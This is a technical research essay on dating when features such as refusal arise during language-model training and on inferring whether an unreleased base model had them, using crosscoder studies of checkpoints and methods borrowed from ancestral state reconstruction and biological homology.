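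The date assigned to a carrier can therefore depend on how researchers identify it. They may date it to step 1,000 or earlier if they look for its firing pattern, but they will date it later if they look for its final direction. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will likewise rotate directions while preserving what the carriers respond to. They didn't test this, although it would fit Tsatsos's finding that frozen probes kept working in chat models whose directions had rotated.

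*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using crosscoders trained on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Some features existed at random initialisation, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about this time, feature directions changed so sharply that a feature's new direction was nearly at right angles to its old one. Directions changed more slowly after that.

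Ge and colleagues dated features by their decoder norms. They tested this method by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature fired. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the norms, so a feature tended to be easier to read when its norm was larger. This supports using norms to date when information becomes readable, but it doesn't show when the model starts to use that information.

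More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 in a sample of 100). Features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Those that detect a repeated sequence, or depend on the wider context, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The two procedures give different estimates of how long features last. Ge and colleagues found that most features that emerged during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Using separate dictionaries for Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues could follow only 43% of the features with the most varied firing at step 1,000 to the end of training, and 0.6% of those with the least varied firing. The studies used different layers and dictionaries, but the methods probably explain part of the gap. A crosscoder imposes one firing pattern on all checkpoints, which makes features more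 likely to appear continuous. Separate dictionaries may miss a narrow feature at one checkpoint and find it again at the next. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders reconstructed layer 11 of Pythia-160M about as well as the other layers, so the missing carriers there may be due more to the dictionary than to the model.

### When a feature begins to affect the output

A third possible birth date is when the feature starts to influence what the model does. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed abruptly, and trained crosscoders on two or three of them at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much setting its activity to zero would shift the model's preference between the right and wrong verb forms.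 This is the feature's indirect effect, IE. The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints:

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value near 1 means the feature affects the task almost only at the later checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of measuring them with separate interventions.

Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. Its features kept changing long after that. Influence shifted from detectors for particular words or word fragments to features for grammatical categories such as prepositions. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, detectors for single languages gave way to features shared between languages. Lindsey and colleagues proposed a similar history for harmful requests, in which general features develop from specific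 ones. However, the fact that specific features appeared first does not show that they combined to form the general ones.

The features behind a behaviour can change while the behaviour continues. Ge and colleagues saw this in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where features for plural nouns appeared first and features marking the end of the intervening phrase appeared later. The features with the largest effect changed during training. If refusal worked like this, the date when a model first refused would not be the date when its current refusal feature appeared.

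Dates based on behaviour can also be too late, because the unembedding matrix, or readout, which turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for every possible next token, is still changing early in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights at 32 checkpoints and found that Pythia's readout reorganised between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo 2 7B, the largest changes came 1% to 3% of the way through the main pretraining stage, but they did not stand out clearly from chance.

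At step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's final vector whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between the two verb forms at chance. He et al. also trained four models of 31 million parameters, three of which differed only in how fast the readout matrix learned. Quadrupling the readout's normal learning rate moved the median peak of its features from step 64 to step 32, and quartering it moved the peak to step 128. With a faster readout, the outputs also caught up sooner with what the probes could detect. The final losses were almost the same, so two equally good models could show an ability at different times because their readouts learned at different rates.

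This matters most for early checkpoints, because the gap closes on several tasks once the readout has reorganised. It probably causes little error for refusal learned in post-training, but more for claims that a very early base model lacks some precursor of refusal.

### How precise a date can be

Palaeontologists treat the oldest known fossil of a group as a minimum age, since earlier members may have left no known fossils. Checkpoints can also give a maximum age, if a feature's absence from a checkpoint is real. Suppose a feature is absent at step 10,000 and present at step 40,000, which are neighbouring checkpoints in the study by Stecher and colleagues. It arose during those 30,000 steps, about a fifth of the 143,000-step run. If a feature is present by step 1,000, the range is much narrower, but it covers most of the period in which Ge and colleagues and He and colleagues saw the largest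 changes.

Pythia's developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps between steps 10,000 and 40,000. By repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining range, a researcher could narrow it to 1,000 steps with five more dictionaries. This works only if the feature appears once and stays. Bayazit and colleagues found that exceptions were uncommon in Pythia, but one detector for "man" had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at the end of training. A search that sampled only the last two of these checkpoints would date its influence far too late.

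The choice of checkpoints can also affect what a crosscoder finds. In He and colleagues' main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of the readout's features peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%.

Matching errors also build up from checkpoint to checkpoint, as they do from layer to layer. Seven checkpoints require six consecutive matches. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, a feature that was present throughout has an unbroken lineage with probability

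0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The other 47% of continuous features would seem to have died and been replaced by new ones. A researcher tracing backwards from the final checkpoint would date 34% of the features to step 40,000 or later, although all of them existed from the start. Misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because dictionaries find some features much more reliably than others. If dictionaries kept missing the same features, more than 53% of the lineages would appear unbroken, but the dates of the unreliable features would be even less accurate.

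Using more checkpoints narrows the range for a date but adds matches that can fail. With 32 checkpoints and the same 10% failure rate per match, only 4% of continuous lineages would survive all 31 matches. Neighbouring checkpoints should be easier to match when they are closer together, but the random differences between dictionaries would remain. One remedy is to compare the checkpoints on either side of a break directly. If an entry at step 10,000 matches one at step 80,000, the feature probably existed at step 40,000 as well. Training a second dictionary for each checkpoint would also help where the misses are random. If a lineage broke only when two independent attempts at the same match both failed, 94% of continuous lineages would survive six matches, but the extra attempts would also raise the chance of a false match.

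A crosscoder needs no such chain, but the memory and computation needed to train it grow with the number of checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 hours on one high-end graphics processor for two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, and 12 hours for three. A crosscoder's dates also depend on the threshold for counting a feature as present. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present where its norm exceeded 0.3. A stricter threshold would give a slowly growing feature a later date.

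None of these four studies followed refusal or deception. They traced mostly grammatical and general features during pretraining, in models with at most 7 billion parameters. A burst of change near step 1,000 of a run that starts from random weights is weak evidence about fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) follows a possible precursor of refusal through OLMo 3's pretraining checkpoints, but with average-difference directions rather than dictionaries. Labunets found a working refusal direction in the OLMo 2 1B checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning. The previous checkpoint is the base model, so the direction could have appeared at any point in that stage.

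## Inferring the state of an ancestor that was not saved

A researcher who has the base model should measure it directly, because inference from its descendants will be less reliable. Ancestral-state reconstruction is for cases where the developer never released the base model, or did not keep an intermediate checkpoint, but did release several models made from it. For example, a company might keep its base model private but publish a chat assistant, a coding model and a translation model all trained from it.

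The released models have to branch off directly from the missing one. Suppose the company publishes only the chat assistant, and a hundred people fine-tune it. Everything those models inherited from the base model came through the assistant, which anyone can measure, so they add no information about the base model, however many there are.

### The history with the fewest changes

*Ancestral Reconstruction* (Joy, Liang and colleagues, 2016) reviews the main methods. The simplest is parsimony, which selects the history that needs the fewest changes. A common version, Fitch's method, goes through the tree twice.

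Suppose models A, B, C and D descend from a missing base model. A and B share a missing parent, X, and C and D share another, Y. The refusal feature is present in A, B and D and absent in C, so biologists would write the tree as ((present, present), (absent, present)).

The first pass runs from the leaves to the root and gives each ancestor a set of possible states. If the children's sets overlap, the ancestor gets the states they share. Otherwise, it gets all the states in both sets, and the method counts one change. X gets {present}, and Y gets {present, absent}, which counts as one change. The base model gets {present}, the only state X and Y share. The second pass runs back from the root. Where an ancestor has more than one possible state, it keeps its parent's state if it can, so Y gets "present". On this reconstruction, the base model and Y had the feature, and C lost it.

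That conclusion depends on treating a gain and a loss as equally likely. Joy and colleagues also describe weighted parsimony, which assigns them different penalties. If the base model lacked the feature, the history with the lowest total penalty has two gains, one on the way to X and one on the way to D. This history ties with the single loss when the penalty for a loss is twice that for a gain. When the penalty for a loss is higher still, the reconstructed base model lacks the feature. A high penalty for losses is plausible for refusal, since developers often install refusal on purpose and seldom set out to remove it.

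Parsimony also ignores branch length, so it treats a brief fine-tune and a long one alike. Bollback (2006) writes in *SIMMAP* that parsimony can also severely understate the uncertainty, because it considers only the histories with the fewest changes.

In *Analysis on the reconstruction accuracy of the Fitch method*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2011) calculated how rare changes must be for the method to work with two-state characters on large, evenly branching trees. If each branch preserves the state with a probability between 1/8 and 7/8, the method's accuracy at the root falls to that of a coin toss as the number of leaves grows. More leaves may not help in a comb-shaped tree either, where one line keeps branching and leaves a single leaf behind each time. If all the branches are equally long and keeping a state is more likely than changing it, the leaf nearest the root is at least as good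 a guide as all the leaves together. For a missing base model, one lightly fine-tuned direct child could be a better guide than dozens of remote descendants.

### Adding a model of change

Likelihood methods replace the count of changes with a model of how often changes happen. The simplest one for a two-state character is a Markov model, in which the chance of a change depends only on the current state. If the feature appears and disappears at the same rate q, the probability that it differs between the two ends of a branch of length t is

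P(change) = 1/2 − 1/2 · exp(−2qt)

For language models, t could be the number of training steps or the distance between the two models' weights. When qt is about 0.11, the probability of change is 0.1. Doubling the branch length raises it to 0.18 rather than 0.2, because a second change can undo the first. On a very long branch the probability approaches 1/2, so the leaf gives almost no information about its ancestor. *Testing the impact of morphological rate heterogeneity on ancestral state reconstruction* shows this effect in flowering plants, where the probability of an ancestral state moved towards 0.5 as the assumed rate of change rose.

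The likelihood of a state at a node is the probability of the observed leaves below that node, given that state. For a node x with children y and z, it is

L_x(s) = [ Σ P(u|s) L_y(u) ] × [ Σ P(u|s) L_z(u) ]

Both sums run over the possible states u, and P(u|s) is the probability that a branch starting in state s ends in state u. At a leaf, L is 1 for the observed state and 0 for the other.

Take the same four models and let every branch have a 0.1 probability of change. If X had the feature, then A and B both kept it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If X lacked it, both gained it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For Y, one child kept its state and the other changed, whichever state Y was in, so both likelihoods are 0.09. The likelihood that the base model had the feature is then

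(0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01) × (0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.09) = 0.0657

| Ancestor | Likelihood if present | Likelihood if absent |
|---|---|---|
| X, parent of A and B | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Y, parent of C and D | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Base model | 0.0657 | 0.0081 |

The maximum likelihood estimate is "present", the state with the higher likelihood. A Bayesian calculation combines the likelihoods with a prior, the probability the researcher gave each state before looking at the leaves. With even prior odds, the probability that the base model had the feature is 0.0657 / (0.0657 + 0.0081), or 0.89. If the researcher had given "present" a prior of 0.2, because few comparable base models have the feature, the result would be 0.67. C and D don't affect either figure, because Y's two likelihoods are equal.

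At these rates, the parsimony history, in which all three ancestors had the feature, has a probability of 0.80. Bollback's program samples possible histories by drawing a state for the root in proportion to its probability, then states for the later ancestors, then the times of any changes along each branch. Repeating this many times shows how often the feature arises on a particular branch. A researcher who is unsure of the tree or the rates can also vary them between repetitions.

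Parsimony and likelihood sometimes give different answers for real species. In an example from Joy and colleagues, the common ancestor of the Galapagos tree finches and ground finches is an insect-eater under parsimony but more probably a seed-eater under likelihood. The difference probably arises because likelihood uses branch lengths, and a change on a short branch is improbable.

### Traits that vary by degree

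Some features of a network vary continuously, such as how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along a fixed direction. The usual statistical model for such features is Brownian motion, a random walk in which the change along a branch of length t has mean zero and variance σ²t. Close relatives therefore tend to have similar values.

If several models descend directly from a missing base model through equally long branches, the best estimate of its value is the average of theirs. For example, if the separation is 6, 7, 7 and 8 in four assistants, the estimate is 7, with a standard error of about 0.4. Under this statistical model, the estimate always falls within the range of the descendants' values. If safety training raised all four from a value of 2, the estimate is therefore badly wrong, and the small standard error makes it look reliable.

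An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process adds a pull towards a central value, which seems to describe safety training more realistically. But the stronger the pull, the less we can infer about the ancestor's state from its descendants.

### When all the descendants had the same training

Two-state characters have the same problem. Suppose a developer made four assistants directly from one missing base model and gave them all safety training, and all four have the refusal feature. The rates in this example are invented, and the prior odds are even.

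If the probability of gaining or losing the feature is 0.1 on each branch, the likelihood is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 if the base model had the feature and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 if it didn't. The probability that it had the feature is then above 0.999.

Now suppose that safety training installs the feature with probability 0.95 in a model that lacks it, and that a model that has it loses it with probability 0.05. Each assistant then has the feature with probability 0.95 whether or not the base model had it. The two likelihoods are therefore equal, and the probability that the base model had the feature stays at its starting value of 0.5.

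Adding a fifth descendant that had no safety training, perhaps a translation model, can be enough to determine whether the ancestor had the feature. Suppose such a model gains the feature with probability 0.02 and loses it with probability 0.05. If the model has the feature, the likelihood is 0.95 for an ancestor with the feature and 0.02 for one without it. If the model lacks the feature, the corresponding likelihoods are 0.05 and 0.98.

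| Descendants observed | Assumed change | Probability that the base model had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Four safety-trained models, all with the feature | 0.1 in either direction | Above 0.999 |
| The same four | Gain 0.95, loss 0.05 | 0.50 |
| The same four, plus an untrained model with the feature | Gain 0.02, loss 0.05 for the fifth | About 0.98 |
| The same four, plus an untrained model without it | Gain 0.02, loss 0.05 for the fifth | About 0.05 |

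At these rates, the safety-trained models would provide no evidence about the base model, even if there were a thousand of them or some lacked the feature. At slightly different rates, a large number of them could be misleading. Suppose a researcher has 100 safety-trained descendants, all with the feature, and still assumes a loss rate of 0.05. If the assumed installation rate is 0.90, the probability that the base model had the feature is 0.996. If the assumed installation rate is 0.98, that probability is 0.04. Researchers are unlikely to know the installation rate well enough to choose between these figures. The calculation also treats the 100 models as independent, although a company probably reuses much of its safety data.

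The fifth model is informative only if the researcher can measure its feature reliably. If the test wrongly reports the feature in 10% of models that lack it and misses it in 10% of models that have it, a positive result gives a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal considerably, so the loss rate of 0.05 may also be too low. With a loss rate of 0.4, the probability that the ancestor had the feature would still be 0.97 if the fifth model had it, but would only fall to 0.29 if the fifth model lacked it. The representation of harm, which survived fine-tuning in the same study, would be a better character to reconstruct than refusal.

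### Tests against known ancestors

Biologists seldom have the true ancestor to compare with their reconstruction, so a few laboratories have created family trees of viruses or molecules and kept the ancestors. In *Experimental Phylogeny of Neutrally Evolving DNA Sequences* (2002), Sanson, Kawashita and colleagues copied a gene repeatedly without selection, splitting the lineage four times to produce 16 final sequences and 15 known ancestors. They accurately recovered the tree and its branch lengths from the final sequences.

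The results are very different when change is directional. In the early 1990s, biologists grew T7, a virus that infects bacteria, with a chemical that causes mutations. They split the lineage repeatedly and stored a sample at every split. Oakley and Cunningham later measured four traits in the stored ancestors and their eight final descendants (*Independent Contrasts Succeed Where Ancestor Reconstruction Fails in a Known Bacteriophage Phylogeny*, 2000). One trait was the diameter of the plaques, the clear patches the virus makes in a layer of bacteria.

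The plaques had shrunk along 14 of the tree's 16 branches. The experimenters had repeatedly reduced each population to a single virus, so harmful mutations built up and the viruses grew less well. The original virus's plaques had an average diameter of 3.02 units, and its descendants' ranged from 0.59 to 1.30. The reconstruction gave 0.82 for the original, with a standard error of 0.16. The estimate was almost 14 standard errors below the true value. Across all four traits and all the ancestors, the average error was 67.7%. It was lowest, at 14.4%, for the shape of the plaques, which had changed the least.

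Oakley and Cunningham point out that the trend itself made the standard errors small. The lineages had changed in parallel and ended up alike, so the method estimated that little had changed. Four assistants with similar safety training would also give small standard errors, making the estimate of their ancestor look more reliable than it is.

An earlier study of the same viruses did accurately reconstruct genetic characters in this tree, where the same change had seldom occurred twice. But in another T7 experiment of the 1990s, the same irreversible deletion arose six separate times, until every final virus had it, and parsimony analysis then placed it in all their ancestors. The accuracy of a reconstruction therefore depends on whether separate lines tend to change in the same way.

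Fossils can improve reconstructions of ancestors. Oakley and Cunningham supplied the original virus's true diameter and reconstructed the other ancestors again. The average error fell only from 39.7% to 32.4%, but the estimates were no longer consistently too small. The standard errors also grew, so every true value was within its 95% confidence interval. For language models, an early checkpoint of the missing base model could serve as the fossil.

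Adding an outgroup, a relative that split off before the others, revealed the trend when the analysis assumed Brownian motion, but only because the outgroup had not gone through the same decline. An assistant from another company would make a poor outgroup for tracing refusal, since it has probably had safety training too.

### Nearly correct ancestors with the wrong trait

In *An experimental phylogeny to benchmark ancestral sequence reconstruction*, Randall, Radford and colleagues (2016) tested whether a nearly correct reconstruction also has the right properties. They started with the gene for a red fluorescent protein, mutated it at random over many rounds, and sometimes kept two variants to create a branch. This produced a tree with 19 leaves and 17 known ancestors, whose proteins glowed red, orange, yellow, green or blue.

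Randall and colleagues ran five reconstruction procedures using only the leaves and the correct tree. All five got about 98% of the amino acids (the units of a protein) right. They then made the incorrectly inferred proteins in the laboratory and compared them with the true ancestors. Two versions of one procedure made almost the same number of mistakes, 71 and 72, but their errors in brightness were 42% and 51%. The number of mistakes in a protein was not strongly related to the size of the error in its properties.

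The inferred colours were more accurate, with only one ancestor placed in the wrong colour class. A single mutation had changed its line from red to green, and the reverse mutation soon turned one of its descendants red again. All five procedures inferred that this ancestor was red. They also gave the next ancestor the right colour but a badly wrong quantum yield, a measure of how efficiently it glows, because the error had spread along the short branch. Similarly, if one round of fine-tuning removed refusal and the next restored it, a researcher who had only the later models would probably miss the loss.

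But the procedures could sometimes recover a trait that most descendants had lost. They inferred the right colour for one ancestor even though only one of its four descendants still had it. Bayesian procedures reproduced the ancestors' properties more accurately than parsimony did.

A researcher could run an analogous experiment with language models. If each weight changed by Brownian motion, they could estimate a missing base model by averaging the weights of its direct descendants, then test the result for refusal. But averaging only cancels changes that differ between the descendants. If safety training shifted all of them in the same direction, the average would keep the shift, and the reconstructed base model might refuse only because its descendants do, even if its weights were very close to the true ones. This is a realistic worry because Laufer and colleagues found siblings more similar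 to each other than to their parent, though only in their documentation and metadata.

Choosing the most probable state for every part of an ancestor can also bias estimates of its overall properties. Williams, Pollock and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Ancestral Protein Reconstruction Methods*, simulated protein evolution and compared three methods. Maximum likelihood got the most amino acids right (93.7%), but it overestimated the ancestors' stability by an average of 1.5 kcal/mol, when their true stability was about 2.5 kcal/mol. Amino acids that slightly weaken a protein are individually uncommon, so a method that always picks the most probable one tends to leave them out. Drawing amino acids at random according to their probabilities got slightly fewer right (92.3%), but the average error in stability was 0.05 kcal/mol.

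The same bias could affect a reconstruction of several refusal features. Suppose each of 11 varieties of refusal has a 0.7 probability of having been present in the base model. Choosing the more probable state for each variety would give a base model with all 11. But the expected number is 7.7, and if the varieties were independent, the chance of all 11 being present would be about 2%. Sampling many possible ancestors would avoid this exaggeration.

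### What a reconstruction needs

A reconstruction starts from a tree supported by evidence other than the trait being reconstructed. If a link in the tree is uncertain, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with each plausible tree and report how much the result changes. The trait needs a definition that applies to every leaf, and the test that detects it needs known error rates.

The rates of change should come from families whose ancestor is available. A researcher could collect released base models that lack the feature and count how many acquired it through safety training. Base models that have the feature would give the rate of loss. Both rates need separate estimates for each kind of training. The counts are likely to be small. If 19 of 20 models acquired the feature, the estimated rate is 0.95, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to above 0.99. For the four assistants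 in the example, with the loss rate still at 0.05, this range of acquisition rates gives a probability between 0.45 and 0.72 that the base model had the feature. Across most of the range, the four assistants remain uninformative about the base model.

The descendants should differ in how developers trained them. Models without safety training are particularly valuable, so a researcher should look for them before adding more assistants. If a company releases only the assistants that refuse, refusal will look more stable than it is. Biologists have a related problem when a trait affects how often lineages branch or die out. Holland, Ketelaar-Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of ancestral state reconstruction for non-neutral traits*, simulated such traits and found that errors exceeded 30% for the deepest tenth of the ancestors when rates of change and extinction were highest.

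Finally, the researcher should give the answer as a probability and check that these probabilities are accurate. Among ancestors given a 0.8 probability of having the feature, about 80% should have it. *Extant Sequence Reconstruction* (Sennett and Theobald, 2024) reports simulations of protein evolution in which models of change with the wrong form often gave probabilities that were too high. It also proposes a check that works on real data, which is to hide part of a living species' sequence, reconstruct it from the rest of the tree, and compare the result with the true sequence.

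For refusal, hiding a leaf and predicting its state would not be enough to test the assumed model of change. Suppose a researcher hides one of the four assistants and wrongly assumes symmetric change. From the other three, the method gives a probability of 0.90 that the hidden assistant has the feature, and it does. The wrong assumption passes the test because safety training has given all four assistants the feature.

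A much better check is to treat a released base model as if it were missing. A researcher could infer its state from its assistants and other direct descendants, then measure the real model. Doing this for many families would show whether the method works for a particular feature. The families would need to resemble the one with the missing ancestor, because rates from models that had little safety training may not apply to models that had a lot.

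Researchers can answer some questions without reconstructing the ancestor. Oakley and Cunningham also tested independent contrasts, a method that compares differences between related lineages to find out whether two traits change together. It estimated the correlations between the virus's traits with an average error of 15%, even though it used the same descendants that had given such poor reconstructions of its ancestors. A researcher could use it to test whether models with a larger separation between harmful and harmless requests also tend to refuse more, without knowing what the missing base model was like.

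## Telling inheritance from independent origin

A reconstruction treats a trait shared by several descendants as a single character. This is a mistake if the descendants acquired the trait separately, as when the same deletion arose six times in the T7 viruses. Biologists check for separate origins with a two-step test, which *Embracing the comparative approach* (Hejnol and Lowe, 2015) applies to nervous systems.

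### Biology's two-step test

The first step is to compare the structures directly. If they have the same position relative to other parts of the body and a similar construction, and the same genes guide their development, homology is a reasonable hypothesis. The second step is to check that hypothesis against a tree based on other evidence. If one ancestor passed the structure on to both species, their relatives on the branches in between should have it too, unless they lost it. The hypothesis fails if separate origins would require fewer changes than one origin and many losses.

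Fly and mouse brains pass the first step. Both have three main divisions, and related genes are active in a similar order from front to back. A fly gene can partly restore the brain of a mouse embryo that lacks its own version. Some biologists concluded that the common ancestor of flies and mice had a three-part brain, but Hejnol and Lowe conclude that the two brains acquired their three parts independently. Nematodes and priapulid worms, which are closer relatives of flies than mice are, have an undivided ring of nerve tissue around the front of the gut. The simplest history is that the common ancestor of flies and these worms had a ring, and that the three divisions evolved later, in the arthropods.

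The gene swap turned out to be weak evidence, because a gene from nematodes, which have no three-part brain, can also partly repair a mutant fly. A successful swap shows that the gene still works with the host's other genes, but it provides little evidence about the donor animal's brain. The same caution applies to experiments that copy activations from one language model into another.

Whether researchers judge a shared trait to be inherited or to have arisen independently also depends on the tree they use. Hejnol and Lowe repeat a thought experiment by the biologist de Pinna. If bats turned out to be the closest relatives of birds, biologists would probably call the wings of both homologous, though the wings themselves would not have changed.

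With language models, the second step is more direct when the ancestor is available. If two fine-tuned models have a feature and the model they both came from lacks it, they acquired it separately. If a third model, fine-tuned on harmless data, also has the feature, the cause may be fine-tuning in general rather than the harmful data used for the first two.

### Deep homology and shared connections

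The same gene can help build structures that are not homologous. *Pax6* is involved in eye development in both vertebrates and cephalopods such as squid. According to *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, their common ancestor had the gene but no camera eye, and the two lineages began using the gene in camera eyes separately. Biologists call this deep homology, meaning that the structures are built from older, inherited components.

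Since single genes are poor evidence, the biologist Wagner proposed looking at how genes interact. On this view, each homologous structure has a character identity network, a core set of interacting genes that makes it that structure and not another. Such a network must occur across the same part of the tree as the structure, and experiments must show that it gives the structure its identity. Eyes fail the first condition, because insects and vertebrates use *Pax6* in different networks.

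Even a similar network isn't proof of inheritance. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, simulated lineages that each had 50 regulatory genes and faced selection for the same new trait. A lineage reaches the target when

CX = z

where X lists the activity of the genes, C gives the effect of each gene on each aspect of the trait, and z is the target. If the target has fewer aspects than there are genes, many settings of X can reach it. If it has as many, there is at most one. In the simulations, lineages that started far apart therefore ended up with similar gene activity when the target was complex, but stayed different when it was simple. They converged less when the effects in C could also evolve.

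Fine-tuning is closer to the last case, since it can change the effects of a network's components as well as their activity. A large model also has far more weights than a small fine-tuning set can determine, so two unrelated models need not learn the same mechanism. The comparison is loose, though, because gradient descent may strongly favour one of the many possible solutions.

Another approach compares connections. Much of a bird's forebrain consists of the dorsal ventricular ridge, and biologists disagree about its counterpart in mammals. Its connections suggested the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. Gene activity in embryos then suggested the amygdala and nearby regions, although more recent genetic work favours the neocortex again. Faunes, Botelho and colleagues (2015), in *On the hodological criterion for homology*, argue that connections should decide which structures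 are homologous, because a brain region is defined by its relations with the rest of the nervous system. They would also count two structures as homologous if separate lineages evolved them in parallel. Their criterion can therefore help establish that two structures are the same kind of thing, but it can't show that both came from one ancestor.

### Measuring the criteria in a network

Each criterion has a rough counterpart in a language model.

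| Criterion | Possible measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Same layer, token position and attention head | Head numbers are arbitrary in independently trained models |
| Structure | The feature's direction and when it fires | Directions are comparable only along common axes |
| Connections | Which components write the feature and which read it | Every later layer can read the residual stream, so connection is a matter of degree |
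| Character identity network | Smallest set of components that produces the feature | Several different sets may do so |
| Agreement with the tree | Presence in the ancestor and its other descendants | Needs the ancestor or informative relatives |

Deep homology applies well to neural networks because a researcher can look in the base model for the inherited component, such as a representation of harm that training separately linked to refusal in two assistants.

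The character identity network is the concept that translates least well to neural networks. Biologists can recognise a gene in another species by its sequence, whatever it does there. An attention head in an unrelated model has no equivalent of a sequence, so a researcher has to match it by its function, but similarity of function is what the researcher is trying to explain. The smallest sufficient set may also not be unique, as Yu, Huang and colleagues found for the neurons behind refusal.

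Connections translate better, because patching can show which components affect a feature and which ones it affects. But almost every component in a transformer has some effect on every later one, so the researcher must choose how large an effect counts as a connection. This choice doesn't arise in a brain, where a nerve fibre either runs between two regions or doesn't.

### Comparing the axes of two models

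Language models allow a further test that has no close counterpart in biology. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, so at first the 700th number in its residual stream has the same role as in the parent. There is no reason to expect models trained from different random starts to use the same axes, since rotating all of a model's activations and adjusting its weights to compensate need not change its outputs.

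If a feature's directions in two models closely match without any adjustment, the models' axes probably have a common origin. If they match only after a researcher fits a rotation between the models, the models probably learned the feature separately.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied such rotations in nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts, and in a much smaller model that tracks nested brackets. The headline figure is that 98% of the decoder directions in one run's sparse autoencoder matched a direction in another's with a cosine above 0.5. In Pythia, the figure was at least 99% in the intermediate layers and 62% in the last. Yet one run's autoencoder reconstructed another run's activations poorly. Its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative in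 most layers.

McCann then fitted the rotation R that brings the second model's activations A₂ as close as possible to the first model's A₁:

R = arg min ‖A₂R − A₁‖

With this rotation, the explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The size of the rotation shows how unrelated the axes were. For a model with d coordinates, the squared distance between R and no rotation at all (the identity matrix I) is

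‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

Here tr(R) is the sum of the cosines between each axis and its rotated version. For a random rotation the cosines average about zero, so the distance in Pythia-70m is about √(2 × 512), or 32.00. McCann measured an average of 31.99.

This is hard to reconcile with the matching decoders. If the axes differ by a random rotation, the best match for a decoder direction among 4,096 others should have a cosine of about 0.16, but McCann reports an average of 0.91 to 0.93. The autoencoders may have started from the same random numbers, with many entries hardly changing during training. Whatever the cause, a high decoder cosine between independently trained models is poor evidence of a common feature unless the dictionary also works on both models.

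Good reconstruction doesn't prove that two models share features either. In the small bracket model, a dictionary also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same averages and covariances as real activations. The rotation may therefore have done little more than align the main directions of variation. Firing patterns are a more demanding test. When McCann applied one Pythia dictionary to two models, the average correlation between an entry's activity in one and its activity in the other was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The independently trained models seem to share many features, but far from all.

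Axes also rotate within a single training run, which limits the coordinate test. McCann applied a dictionary from step 3,000 of one Pythia-70m run to the same layer at step 143,000. The explained variance was −0.86, and a fitted rotation raised it to 0.73. The rotation's size was 16.81, so by the formula above the average cosine between an axis and its rotated version was 0.72. The later checkpoint descends from the earlier one, yet its features would fail a strict coordinate test. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but Ge and colleagues also saw feature directions turn sharply early in training.

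A failed coordinate test can't rule out inheritance, because an inherited direction may have rotated during training. Tsatsos found that directions usually rotate less in fine-tuned models, so the test is more useful for them. Even clearly passing the test doesn't show that the ancestor had the feature. Fine-tuning could create the feature separately in two descendants, and the two directions would still be comparable because both models inherited the ancestor's axes.

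### Untrained networks as a null

Some measures of similarity avoid the problem of axes altogether. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in another. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row for each input and the averages subtracted, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either model's activations does not affect it.

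*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used CKA to compare 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average score was 0.612, while versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864. The trained models' score is therefore not evidence that they had learned much the same thing, although a researcher who took zero as the baseline would probably read it that way. A second measure, based on how often inputs had the same nearest neighbours, gave 0.435 for trained models and 0.592 for untrained ones.

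The untrained networks were probably similar because they passed the same text through similar architectures. Trained models may still share features, because an overall similarity score can fall while a particular feature becomes more alike. Claims about a feature therefore need a null for that feature. For refusal, a researcher could fit a rotation between two untrained networks and test whether a probe for harmful requests transfers between them. If it does, the vocabulary of the requests may be enough to explain a transfer between trained models.

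Usama and Chang also found that similarity depended on where in the network they measured it. They divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer, barely higher than between the untrained networks, and 0.274 after it. If refusal behaves like these reasoning problems, two unrelated assistants could represent a request similarly in their early layers and still decline it in very different ways.

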